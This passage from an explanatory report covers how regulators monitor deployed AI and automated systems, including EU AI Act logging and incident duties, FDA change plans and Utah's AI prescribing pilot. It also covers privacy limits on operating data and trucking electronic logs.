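Five duties supply evidence once the hospital is using the system.

| Duty | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring |
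| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Keep them for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, watch how the system operates and pass relevant information to the provider; if it may present a risk, suspend use and tell the provider and the authority |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan, to check that it still meets the requirements |
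| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act |

Article 12 lets providers choose most of the events their systems log, so the technical standards on logging matter a lot. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for slow investigations. If a review of patient records shows after a year that the system underrated older patients, the hospital may already have deleted the logs from the first months.

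The hospital's duty to suspend use of the system comes closest to making safe operation a condition of its use. But the hospital must judge when to suspend it, because the Act sets no error rate at which the system must stop.

The provider's monitoring can detect problems much sooner than a single hospital could. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals sees ten truly urgent patients a day, and the system normally gives 2% of them low priority. If that rate doubles everywhere, the sequential test used earlier for the taxis needs data from about 600 urgent patients to detect the change, the number that would normally produce 12 errors. One hospital would need about 60 days to see that many, while the provider could reach the same number in five days by pooling the data. Somebody still has to review the patients' records promptly, because a wrong priority is harder to notice than a crash.

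Pooling also assumes that all twelve hospitals use the same system. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for deciding when two systems sold for a listed use count as the same. If one hospital's engineers have altered their copy, its errors may be poor evidence of how the other copies perform. An authority investigating an incident there would face the same problem when deciding which other hospitals must act. Ferrario recommends that providers describe a system's purpose more precisely and report its performance in a standard form, so that others can compare copies.

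The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked.

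Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They have ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that retrains a model every night therefore needs to archive each version.

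Article 73's reporting duty is narrower for medical devices. If the triage system contributes to a death, the provider reports it under medical device law, which has its own deadlines. The provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, such as unlawful discrimination against older patients. Providers of some systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group report instead to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to national authorities.

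In 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on how serious AI incidents should be reported (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). It had still not published the final guidance by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### When an update needs a new assessment

The system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned correction to an on-screen spelling mistake would normally do neither. If the hospital started using the triage scores to decide whom to send home, the system's intended purpose would change even if the software stayed the same.

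Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes these as changes within an allowed "envelope", with the expected shifts in performance also defined beforehand.

The triage system's provider could have planned for retraining on recent patients. Its documentation might name the permitted data, specify that the model's design stays fixed, and require each new version to miss no more than 2% of urgent patients overall and no more than 3% in any age group. Overnight retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. The new fairness rules and explanations would require one if they affected compliance, unless the provider had planned for them too.

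A well-intended update can still fall outside the exemption. *Update Opacity* lists corrective actions prompted by monitoring as a separate category, because evidence of a serious risk may also help show that a system has changed substantially. A provider that finds a dangerous fault may therefore have to choose between switching the system off and waiting for a new assessment of the repair. Planning for likely repairs at the start would reduce that delay.

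The provider makes most of these judgements first. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the documentation duties into questions for providers, including how they distinguish relevant changes from minor ones and how they ensure that monitoring results lead to corrective action. An authority can check the written answers later, but they do not make the original decision independent.

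If the hospital's engineers substantially modify the system, the hospital becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate, including by sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A hospital that makes a small technical change without checking its legal effect could become responsible for the whole assessment.

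### Can a single assessment cover a system that keeps changing?

Nannini and colleagues object that both self-assessment and outside assessment work only if an assessor can test a system at one point in time and show that its behaviour will stay within limits, but a system that keeps learning is designed to change after the test.

The exemption for planned changes works best when the changes are separate events, as when a provider tests version 12 before replacing version 11. It is harder to apply to a system that builds up a memory of past cases and gradually starts to treat new ones differently. The provider can set bounds on such a change but cannot predict its course. Nannini and colleagues say the Commission has not yet explained whether this kind of change counts as "foreseen".

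Older guidance does not settle the question either. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. When a product changes gradually, there is no obvious moment to apply this test, because the hospital never receives a new product.

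One answer, proposed in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) for AI that assesses creditworthiness, is to limit what can change. The system may modify only the software around the AI model, using a fixed set of edits and components, and a fixed rule determines which edits are accepted. The provider can therefore describe, before deployment, every configuration the system could reach. This fits the exemption well, but it makes the quality of the acceptance rule crucial. The proposal has no mechanism for monitoring bias, and its experiments could not test for bias because the data contained no protected characteristics such as age or sex.

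Another option is to assess the method that produces new versions. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that for a system that retrains, the accuracy level declared under the Act should describe the training recipe, because a test of one version does not describe the next. The provider would state how often a training run produces a version that fails the acceptance criteria.

Suppose that happens in 5% of runs. Over 30 nights of retraining, the chance of at least one unacceptable version is

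1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The provider should therefore expect some versions to be bad and test every version before release. If the test misses a tenth of the bad ones, about 0.15 a month reach the hospitals, or one every seven months. An assessor can judge whether that rate is tolerable before the first retraining. The figure is reliable only while new data resemble the data used to estimate it, and an outbreak could make them differ.

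Nannini and colleagues would also have the provider save snapshots of the system's state at set intervals, compare its behaviour with that found in the original assessment, and reassess it if the difference passed a threshold. They argue that a provider that cannot trace how a high-risk system's behaviour drifts cannot show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and so cannot lawfully sell it. This reading is demanding, but it follows from the duty to check continuing compliance.

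The Act doesn't specify how much drift is acceptable. Article 72 sets no failure rate or level of statistical confidence. deVadoss contrasts the Act's static assessment with his own proposal for a certified failure rate that expires. The ETSI method described earlier could supply thresholds, although the provider would choose many of them. The planned-change exemption seems sufficient for updates tested one at a time. For systems that change continuously, the Commission still needs to specify how much change requires a new assessment.

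### The law after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The triage system is in both groups, so on a literal reading the earlier date applies to it.

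The Omnibus also changed the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first main duties begin. Providers must still have a plan and can now adapt it to their own organisation, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare.

Sources differ on when Articles 72 and 73 apply to AI in products. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says both have applied since 2 August 2026. Law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents transparency as the main new duty on that date and lists product-based high-risk systems under August 2028.

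The amended text supports Digital Policy Alert on the formal date. Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

In practice, however, the two articles cover almost no systems yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the main requirements start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole Act, including monitoring and incident reporting, except for its bans on certain practices.

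On the best reading, therefore, Articles 72 and 73 are in force but place no practical duty on the maker of a product-based system sold today. The duty will not apply in August 2028 either, unless the maker significantly redesigns the system. A court could read the provisions differently. The gap matters less for medical devices, because medical device law already requires makers to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

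Under the exemption, a maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without an AI Act assessment, provided the design stays the same. This gives makers a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve safety. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

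The Omnibus moved machinery, including many industrial robots, into the group of products governed mainly by their own laws. By 2 August 2028, new machinery rules must still reflect the AI Act's requirements for logging, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application.

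The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, such as retraining on images from more hospitals. The second, called the modification protocol, sets acceptance criteria and explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that nonbinding FDA guidance recommends that the maker record any change that fails the criteria and not release it.

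An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and judging image quality. In one study supporting the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used it to scan patients, and five cardiologists assessed the images. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA singled out the device because its maker had used a change control plan for future modifications.

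A plan for software like this might let the maker retrain it on images from a new model of probe. The maker would test the new version on scans kept out of the training data, and release it only if cardiologists could use at least as many of the images as before. The maker should compare each new version with the one the FDA authorised, because small losses between versions could otherwise add up, as with the taxis' updates.

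*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that the FDA's plans and the AI Act have much in common. Both allow retraining that follows an approved description, and both expect the maker to monitor whether predictions stay accurate, using measures and patient groups chosen before approval. The main difference is who examines the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising the device, whereas under the AI Act a provider of recruitment software can write and assess its own plan. Under both systems, the maker tests individual updates once a plan is in place.

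Passing such a test does not show how well an update works in hospitals. Nurses may use the software differently from the people in the study, or a hospital may treat patients who were rare in the test data. US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, generally within 30 days. But these reports, like the US crash reports on automated vehicles, don't show how much the products are used, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They may also omit a late diagnosis caused by a poor image if nobody traces the delay to the software.

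In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use, including how to detect drift, which data to use and what should trigger a response. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request did not represent proposed or final regulatory expectations, so it created no general duty to report error rates. The FDA's framework for approving planned changes remains more developed than its methods for checking their effects.

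### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah ties an AI system's autonomy to the number of cases it has handled. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

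The first stage can prevent harm, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the physician still sees every case, but a patient may already be using the wrong treatment when the physician notices. In the third stage, many errors may go unseen. The short list of treatments makes this more acceptable than it would be for drugs with severe side effects.

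The statistics used for the taxis also show how much each stage can establish. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the AI stays the same and that the physician recognises every error, but a physician who approves dozens of good prescriptions in a row may start to look less carefully.

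Suppose the AI treats 70 patients a week in the final stage, a physician checks 20 of them, and one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong. The physician would find an error about once every ten weeks. By then, three or four patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be tolerable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug that could cause lasting injury.

Some mistakes also take time to appear. Acne treatments often need two or three months to show their full effect. At ten patients a day, the AI would reach its 500th case in 50 days, before anyone knew how well most of the treatments had worked. Reviewers can catch a missed allergy on the first day, but they can't tell from the decisions alone that the AI often chooses treatments that are too weak.

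The Utah pilot resembles California's staged permits for driverless vehicles, on a much smaller scale. The number of patients or miles shows how much a system has been used, but regulators also need to know what happened during that use. A stronger version of the pilot would set a maximum error rate for each stage, wait to see how patients fared before reducing supervision, and bring back full review after a major software update or a cluster of errors.

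## What limits does privacy place on collecting operating data?

A record detailed enough to explain a collision also shows where people went, who was with them and what they were doing. The example taxis film passengers getting in outside their homes, and other people on the pavement. If each of the 1,000 taxis saves 40 clips of 14 seconds a day, as suggested earlier, the fleet collects about 156 hours of street video daily, nearly all of it showing people who had nothing to do with an accident.

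Passengers at least choose to take the taxi, but emergency patients whose details go into a triage system often have no realistic alternative. The taxi log records remote operators whenever they help, including their response times to the second, and a hospital's log can show which nurse overruled the software. Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to be recorded and usually don't know that a taxi has saved a clip of them.

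Data about one person can also reveal something about another who is not in the data. According to *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, the movements of someone's acquaintances can contain up to 94% of the information that helps predict where that person goes. For strangers who tend to arrive at the same places at similar times, the figure is up to 85%.

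### Why removing names is not enough

Even if an operator replaces each passenger's name with a random number before sharing the log, the pattern of places and times can still single the passenger out. The best-known study of this problem, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013), examined 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. According to PhoneArena's *95% of mobile phone users leave location data more unique than fingerprints*, the data covered April 2006 to June 2007 and came from an unnamed Western country.

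The data gave each person's location only to the nearest phone antenna and the nearest hour. The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. Someone who knew four places a person had been, and roughly when, could usually find that person's whole trace.

Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would still have about 10^(−0.1) ≈ 79% of the original uniqueness.

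Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset and that more people would share the same points in a larger one. The health-data researcher Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this objection on three months of data from a million people. De Montjoye was defending his own earlier result, but the test is easy to follow.

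El Emam's method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person. Two points made 86% of people unique in a sample of 200,000. The method predicts from this that 30% would be unique among the full million, but the actual figure was 69%. Farzanehfar and colleagues' own model predicts that four points would make 93% of people unique in a country of 60 million. They also proved a lower bound of 22%, assuming that people's traces are independent of one another.

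However, a unique trace has no name attached, so an attacker needs matching outside information to identify someone, and real information is patchy. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* tested seven published attacks on a week of phone records from 2.16 million people in Shanghai. The attacks used location data from a social network and a review service to find the same people in the phone records. All seven scored below 20% on a measure that gives full credit for ranking the right person first and partial credit for ranking them slightly lower. The outside data and the phone records often disagreed about place or time, and the social network's app had supplied only about four records per user. Attacks designed to tolerate such mismatches did better, by more than 17%.

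The 95% is therefore the share of people an attacker with accurate knowledge could single out, which may be more than attackers would identify in practice. For taxis, the real risk may be closer to 95%, because the log records positions to within metres and a trip often starts at the passenger's front door.

The operator can also make a log less revealing by sorting it by vehicle rather than by customer account. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that 89.5% of traces were unique in a set of people's daily movements. It suggests that such traces are so distinctive because they include homes and workplaces, whereas a taxi's trace does not follow one person's routine.

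Operating data can expose individual trips even when vehicle numbers are disguised. New York released taxi records with weakly disguised cab numbers, and outsiders recovered the numbers and identified the drivers. As *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* explains, press photographs of celebrities often show the cab's number, so anyone could look up where the celebrity had gone. People can photograph a driverless taxi's number plate in the same way.

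Hiding the place and date does not reliably protect privacy either. The public dataset *YJMob100K* contains the movements of 100,000 people in an undisclosed Japanese city. Its creators rounded locations to squares 500 metres wide and times to half-hours, and they removed the calendar dates. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) compared the density of people on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, allowing for rotation and mirroring. They found an almost perfect match with Nagoya.

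Mishra and colleagues then looked for days without the usual commuting peaks. They found five such weekdays, which matched Japan's public holidays only if the data began on 15 September 2019. The quietest day was the day of a typhoon. They did not link the traces to named people, but an attacker who knew the real places and dates could start matching the traces to other records. They also tested three ways of disguising the data. Settings strong enough to protect people made the data nearly useless, and milder ones left most of the revealing structure in place.

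### What the GDPR lets an operator keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, taking account of current and developing technology. A taxi log without names is usually not anonymous to an operator that also has the customer accounts.

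Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the operator must collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, must not reuse them for an incompatible one, and must not keep them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. These rules can conflict with the aims of monitoring. An auditor wants a log with no gaps, investigators may need it a year later, and its most valuable use may be to explain a failure that nobody foresaw.

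The GDPR allows for legal duties, so it conflicts with record-keeping less than it seems to. Article 6 lets an operator process personal data without consent if the law requires the processing. The right to erasure does not cover data the operator needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. If the AI Act requires a hospital to keep certain logs for six months, a patient cannot make the hospital delete them after one month.

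However, these exceptions cover only what is necessary. Suppose a taxi passenger asks the operator to erase their data three weeks after an uneventful trip. The operator can keep the mileage and time-stamped events that its permit requires, but it would struggle to justify keeping the cabin video just in case it proves useful. If the taxi had hit a cyclist, the operator would have good grounds to keep the video, because it might show whether the passenger interfered with the controls.

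An operator with a vague duty to keep adequate logs may lose its permit if it keeps too little data or break data protection law if it keeps too much. The permit should therefore list which data to collect, why, and when to delete them. Nobody can list in advance the data relevant to unforeseen failures, so the operator could also keep a small random sample of full recordings for a few months and let only safety investigators see it.

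Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for health data, such as a triage system's inputs. Article 35 requires an assessment of the privacy risks before anyone starts to monitor public areas systematically on a large scale, which probably applies to a fleet of taxis with cameras.

### Insurers, employers and police

Data collected for safety are also useful to others. Insurers, for example, could use precise location and driving data to set premiums. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling such data from millions of vehicles without proper notice or consent, through the Smart Driver feature of its OnStar connected-car service.

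According to the complaint, GM used a misleading process to enrol drivers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*, a law firm's summary, says many drivers did not understand that they had joined a data-collection programme, or that their data would go to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers.

The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must also obtain drivers' consent and give them more control over their data, as CBT News' *FTC bans GM from selling driver data amid privacy violations* reports. Because GM settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

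The order relies heavily on consent, which works poorly for compulsory monitoring. A passenger can avoid the data collection that a taxi's permit requires only by not taking the taxi, and a pedestrian cannot opt out at all. The law or the permit would have to forbid the operator from selling the data or using it for anything but safety.

Employers may also be tempted to rank remote operators using the same log entries that show whether they respond quickly enough to stranded taxis. If pay depended on the ranking, some operators might approve a manoeuvre before looking properly, which would make the taxis more dangerous. Employers could avoid this by using the response times to set staffing levels and examining individual records only after an incident.

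Police could ask for every clip recorded on a certain street during the hour of a burglary. That might solve the crime, but the clips would also show people visiting a clinic or attending a protest there. Requiring police to get a court order for a specific place and time would limit such searches. Deleting uneventful clips early would further limit what police could obtain.

### Sending less data

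The simplest technical protection is to process the data inside the vehicle. A taxi could count its close encounters with pedestrians, send the daily total and delete the video. But if its software failed to detect a pedestrian, the count would omit that encounter too. Keeping all the data on board for 30 days would let investigators check the counts, but this would take about 42 terabytes of storage per taxi, even with compressed video.

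If a system uploads clips only when something triggers its recorder, most footage of everyday life stays out of the operator's archive, but so does footage of any failure that doesn't trigger the recorder.

Secure aggregation lets an authority learn a total without seeing the individual figures. Suppose taxis A, B and C have had 2, 0 and 1 collisions. Each pair of taxis agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 417 for A and B, 268 for A and C, and 152 for B and C, the taxis send:

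A: 2 + 417 + 268 = 687

B: 0 − 417 + 152 = −265

C: 1 − 268 − 152 = −419

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each message on its own looks completely random.

This method would work well for a monthly collision count, but the authority could not see that taxi A had most of the collisions. If a faulty taxi reported 10,000 collisions, the total would be useless and the authority could not tell which taxi was responsible. If a taxi lost its connection halfway through, its random numbers would not cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover them.

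A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that its data pass a check without showing the data. For example, a taxi operator first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular log, then produces a mathematical proof that every speed in that log is at or below 40 km/h. If one entry shows 48 km/h, the operator cannot produce a valid proof. The authority can check the proof without learning where the taxis went.

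The proof, like a seal on the log, cannot reveal wrong readings or missing events. Somebody also has to choose the check in advance, and investigators would not learn from a failed check why the taxi was speeding. Such proofs are therefore better suited to routine compliance than to accident investigation.

### Adding noise to crash counts

Even a plain total can expose someone. If a district's published count of injury crashes rises from 0 to 1 in the week a neighbour came home with a broken arm, readers can guess the rest. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published figure. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of results S,

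P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.5, any published result is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with a given person's crash in the data as without it. Readers can therefore learn little about whether that person had a crash.

If each person is involved in no more than one crash, adding or removing a person changes a count by at most 1. The standard method then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a spread of 1/ε = 2. The noise stays within

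ln(20) / 0.5 ≈ 6

crashes of zero 95% of the time. It is the same size whether the true count is 2 or 2,000. The table applies it to an invented fleet total and to one quiet district.

| Count | True figure | Range of 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, first year | 200 | 194 to 206 |
| Whole fleet, second year | 240 | 234 to 246 |
| Quiet district, first year | 1 | −5 to 7 |
| Quiet district, second year | 4 | −2 to 10 |

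The 20% rise across the fleet is clear. Crashes in the district have quadrupled, but there is about a 20% chance that the second published figure is lower than the first. False alarms are also likely. Among 20 districts with no crashes, about two would appear to have had three or more.

Publishing more often makes this worse. If the authority published the year-to-date total every week, a crash in January could affect 52 figures. Under the simplest accounting, the same overall protection would need 52 times as much noise, or about ±312 crashes. More efficient methods exist for running totals, but they still add noise.

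Noisy counts would also be unsuitable for decisions about the permit. The sequential test described earlier raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 100. Each injury crash doubles that ratio, so an error of six crashes changes it by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. The authority should keep exact counts confidential and use them for these decisions, adding noise only to the figures it publishes.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

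US securities regulators built a vast compulsory monitoring system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and then had to remove personal data from it. CAT records orders for shares and listed options from when a broker receives them until they are filled or cancelled.

Regulators wanted the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) because trading had spread over many exchanges, each with its own records. Their older request system, "blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it cannot reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan the CAT, and it approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported the CAT fully in operation in July 2024.

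The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says the commission expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

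Personal data caused a separate dispute. The original plan was to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers, which identify Americans for tax. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, complained in *Government in the Dark* that the government was holding such data on every investor, whether or not they had broken any rule. Another industry group argued that the collection violated the constitutional right to privacy. A central store of this data would also attract hackers.

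The SEC gradually reduced the personal data it required. In 2020 it stopped requiring Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, extended this exemption to all customers and required the system's operator to delete the data it had already stored.

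The CAT kept a pseudonym for each customer. A broker converts the customer's social security number into a hash and sends it to an isolated part of the system, which converts the hash into a customer code. The code is the same at every broker, so regulators can follow one customer's orders across the whole market. If they need the customer's name, they ask the broker.

Critics of this arrangement noted that once regulators have matched a name to a code, they can see all of that investor's trades indefinitely, including ones unrelated to the original inquiry. The hash can also be reversed, because there are only a billion possible social security numbers and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. The SEC kept the hashes anyway, because without them the system could not recognise a returning customer. It relies more on strict limits on who can reach the database than on cryptography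 to protect the data.

The change also moved some of the privacy problem elsewhere, because regulators now get names through blue sheets or manual requests, and blue sheets can contain social security numbers in readable form. Brokers have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. That delay seems worth accepting to keep millions of uninvolved investors' names out of a central database, since most inquiries into past trades can wait two weeks.

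The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself has survived, and FINRA, whose affiliate runs it, still calls its role essential. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and collect substantially the same data, without the personal details, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The proposal would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use the data, and only for regulatory purposes, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

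A taxi regulator could copy the basic design by receiving trip records labeled with codes, while the operator kept the passengers' names and supplied one only after an incident. Most safety questions don't require following the same passenger from trip to trip, so the operator could use a new code for every trip instead of lasting pseudonyms like the CAT's.

### Deleting personal data from a sealed log

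Deletion seems incompatible with a hash chain, which reveals any missing entry. The solution is to keep the personal content outside the chain:

1. The taxi creates a random key for each trip and uses it to encrypt the passenger's details, the route and the cabin video.
2. It stores the encrypted file separately and writes only the file's hash, a trip code and the non-personal events to the log.
3. When the retention period ends, the operator destroys the key and records the date and reason in the log.

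Once the operator deletes the key, nobody can read the file, and the operator can then delete the file too. Neither deletion changes the log, so the chain still passes every check. An auditor can see that a file existed and when the operator made it unreadable. If each taxi makes 20 trips a day, the fleet needs 20,000 keys a day, which take up only 640 kilobytes.

The hash must be computed from the encrypted file, not from the personal details. If the log contained a hash of the passenger's phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched, as with the CAT's social security numbers. That method doesn't work on a file encrypted under a random key that no longer exists.

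The GDPR does not prescribe a method of erasure, so whether destroying the encryption key is enough depends on whether anyone could still recover the content. A forgotten backup of the key would leave it recoverable. Using separate keys for the cabin and street cameras would let an operator erase a passenger's video and keep the street footage. But a street clip may show 30 people, and erasing it for one of them would also destroy the evidence about the others.

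An operator could also destroy a key to get rid of evidence against itself, and the log would show only that the file had become unreadable. To prevent this, an outside custodian could hold a second copy of each key until the retention period ends. A collision report would suspend the retention period, and the custodian would keep its copy until the investigators had finished.

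## Does compulsory monitoring make operation safer?

A duty to monitor can increase compliance, improve detection of violations or reduce harm, and it can do one without the others. If trucks must record their drivers' hours electronically, more drivers may obey the legal limits and inspectors may catch more of those who don't, but the roads become safer only if fewer people are hurt.

American trucking provides the closest thing to an experiment on whether compulsory monitoring improves safety. Compliance improved after monitoring became compulsory, but crashes do not seem to have fallen. Trends in aviation are more encouraging, though it is harder to tell what caused them. The evidence so far from cloud security and hospitals is about how organisations monitor, with very little on whether monitoring reduces harm.

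### Electronic logs in American trucks

US law limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers are dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), drivers may work up to 14 hours a day and drive for only part of that time. They used to write their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. An electronic logging device instead uses engine data to record driving time automatically.

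*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from the US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), made electronic logging devices compulsory for most drivers. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017, with stricter penalties from April 2018. The government had forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

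Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used this difference to estimate the mandate's effect. They compared eight of those large companies with smaller ones, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

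effect = (change at small companies) − (change at large companies)

If violations rose by 10% at small companies and 4% at large ones, the extra 6 percentage points would be attributed to the mandate. This is valid only if violations in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the mandate.

The mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours rules. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of those rules. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%.

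MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* gives the researchers' unadjusted figures from an earlier version of the study. The table compares average weekly counts in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and 2018.

| Type of company | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | up 43% | up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | up 19% | up by a similar amount |
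| Large companies | up 6.5% | slightly down, not statistically significant |

Pay probably explains this, since most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who can no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel can make up some of the lost income by driving faster, and the device was meant to enforce limits on hours, not speed.

The crash figures are less certain than the violation figures. More small companies may have been operating in 2018, or they may have driven more miles. The researchers allowed for this using company registrations and an index of freight shipments, and still found no improvement. But neither measure shows how many miles the small companies drove, so the researchers could not calculate crashes per mile. The study also covers less than nine months after the mandate began. The published paper concludes only that small companies' crashes did not fall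 relative to those of large companies, and may have risen.

An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* objected that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after. His "before" period includes more than three months of the mandate, and violations could have risen among single-truck companies even as they fell across the industry. He did not dispute the crash findings. His explanation also fits the researchers' argument fairly well, because he credited the fall to managers being able to see how fast their trucks were going, using systems that companies often buy along with the logging devices.

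### Why better compliance might not prevent crashes

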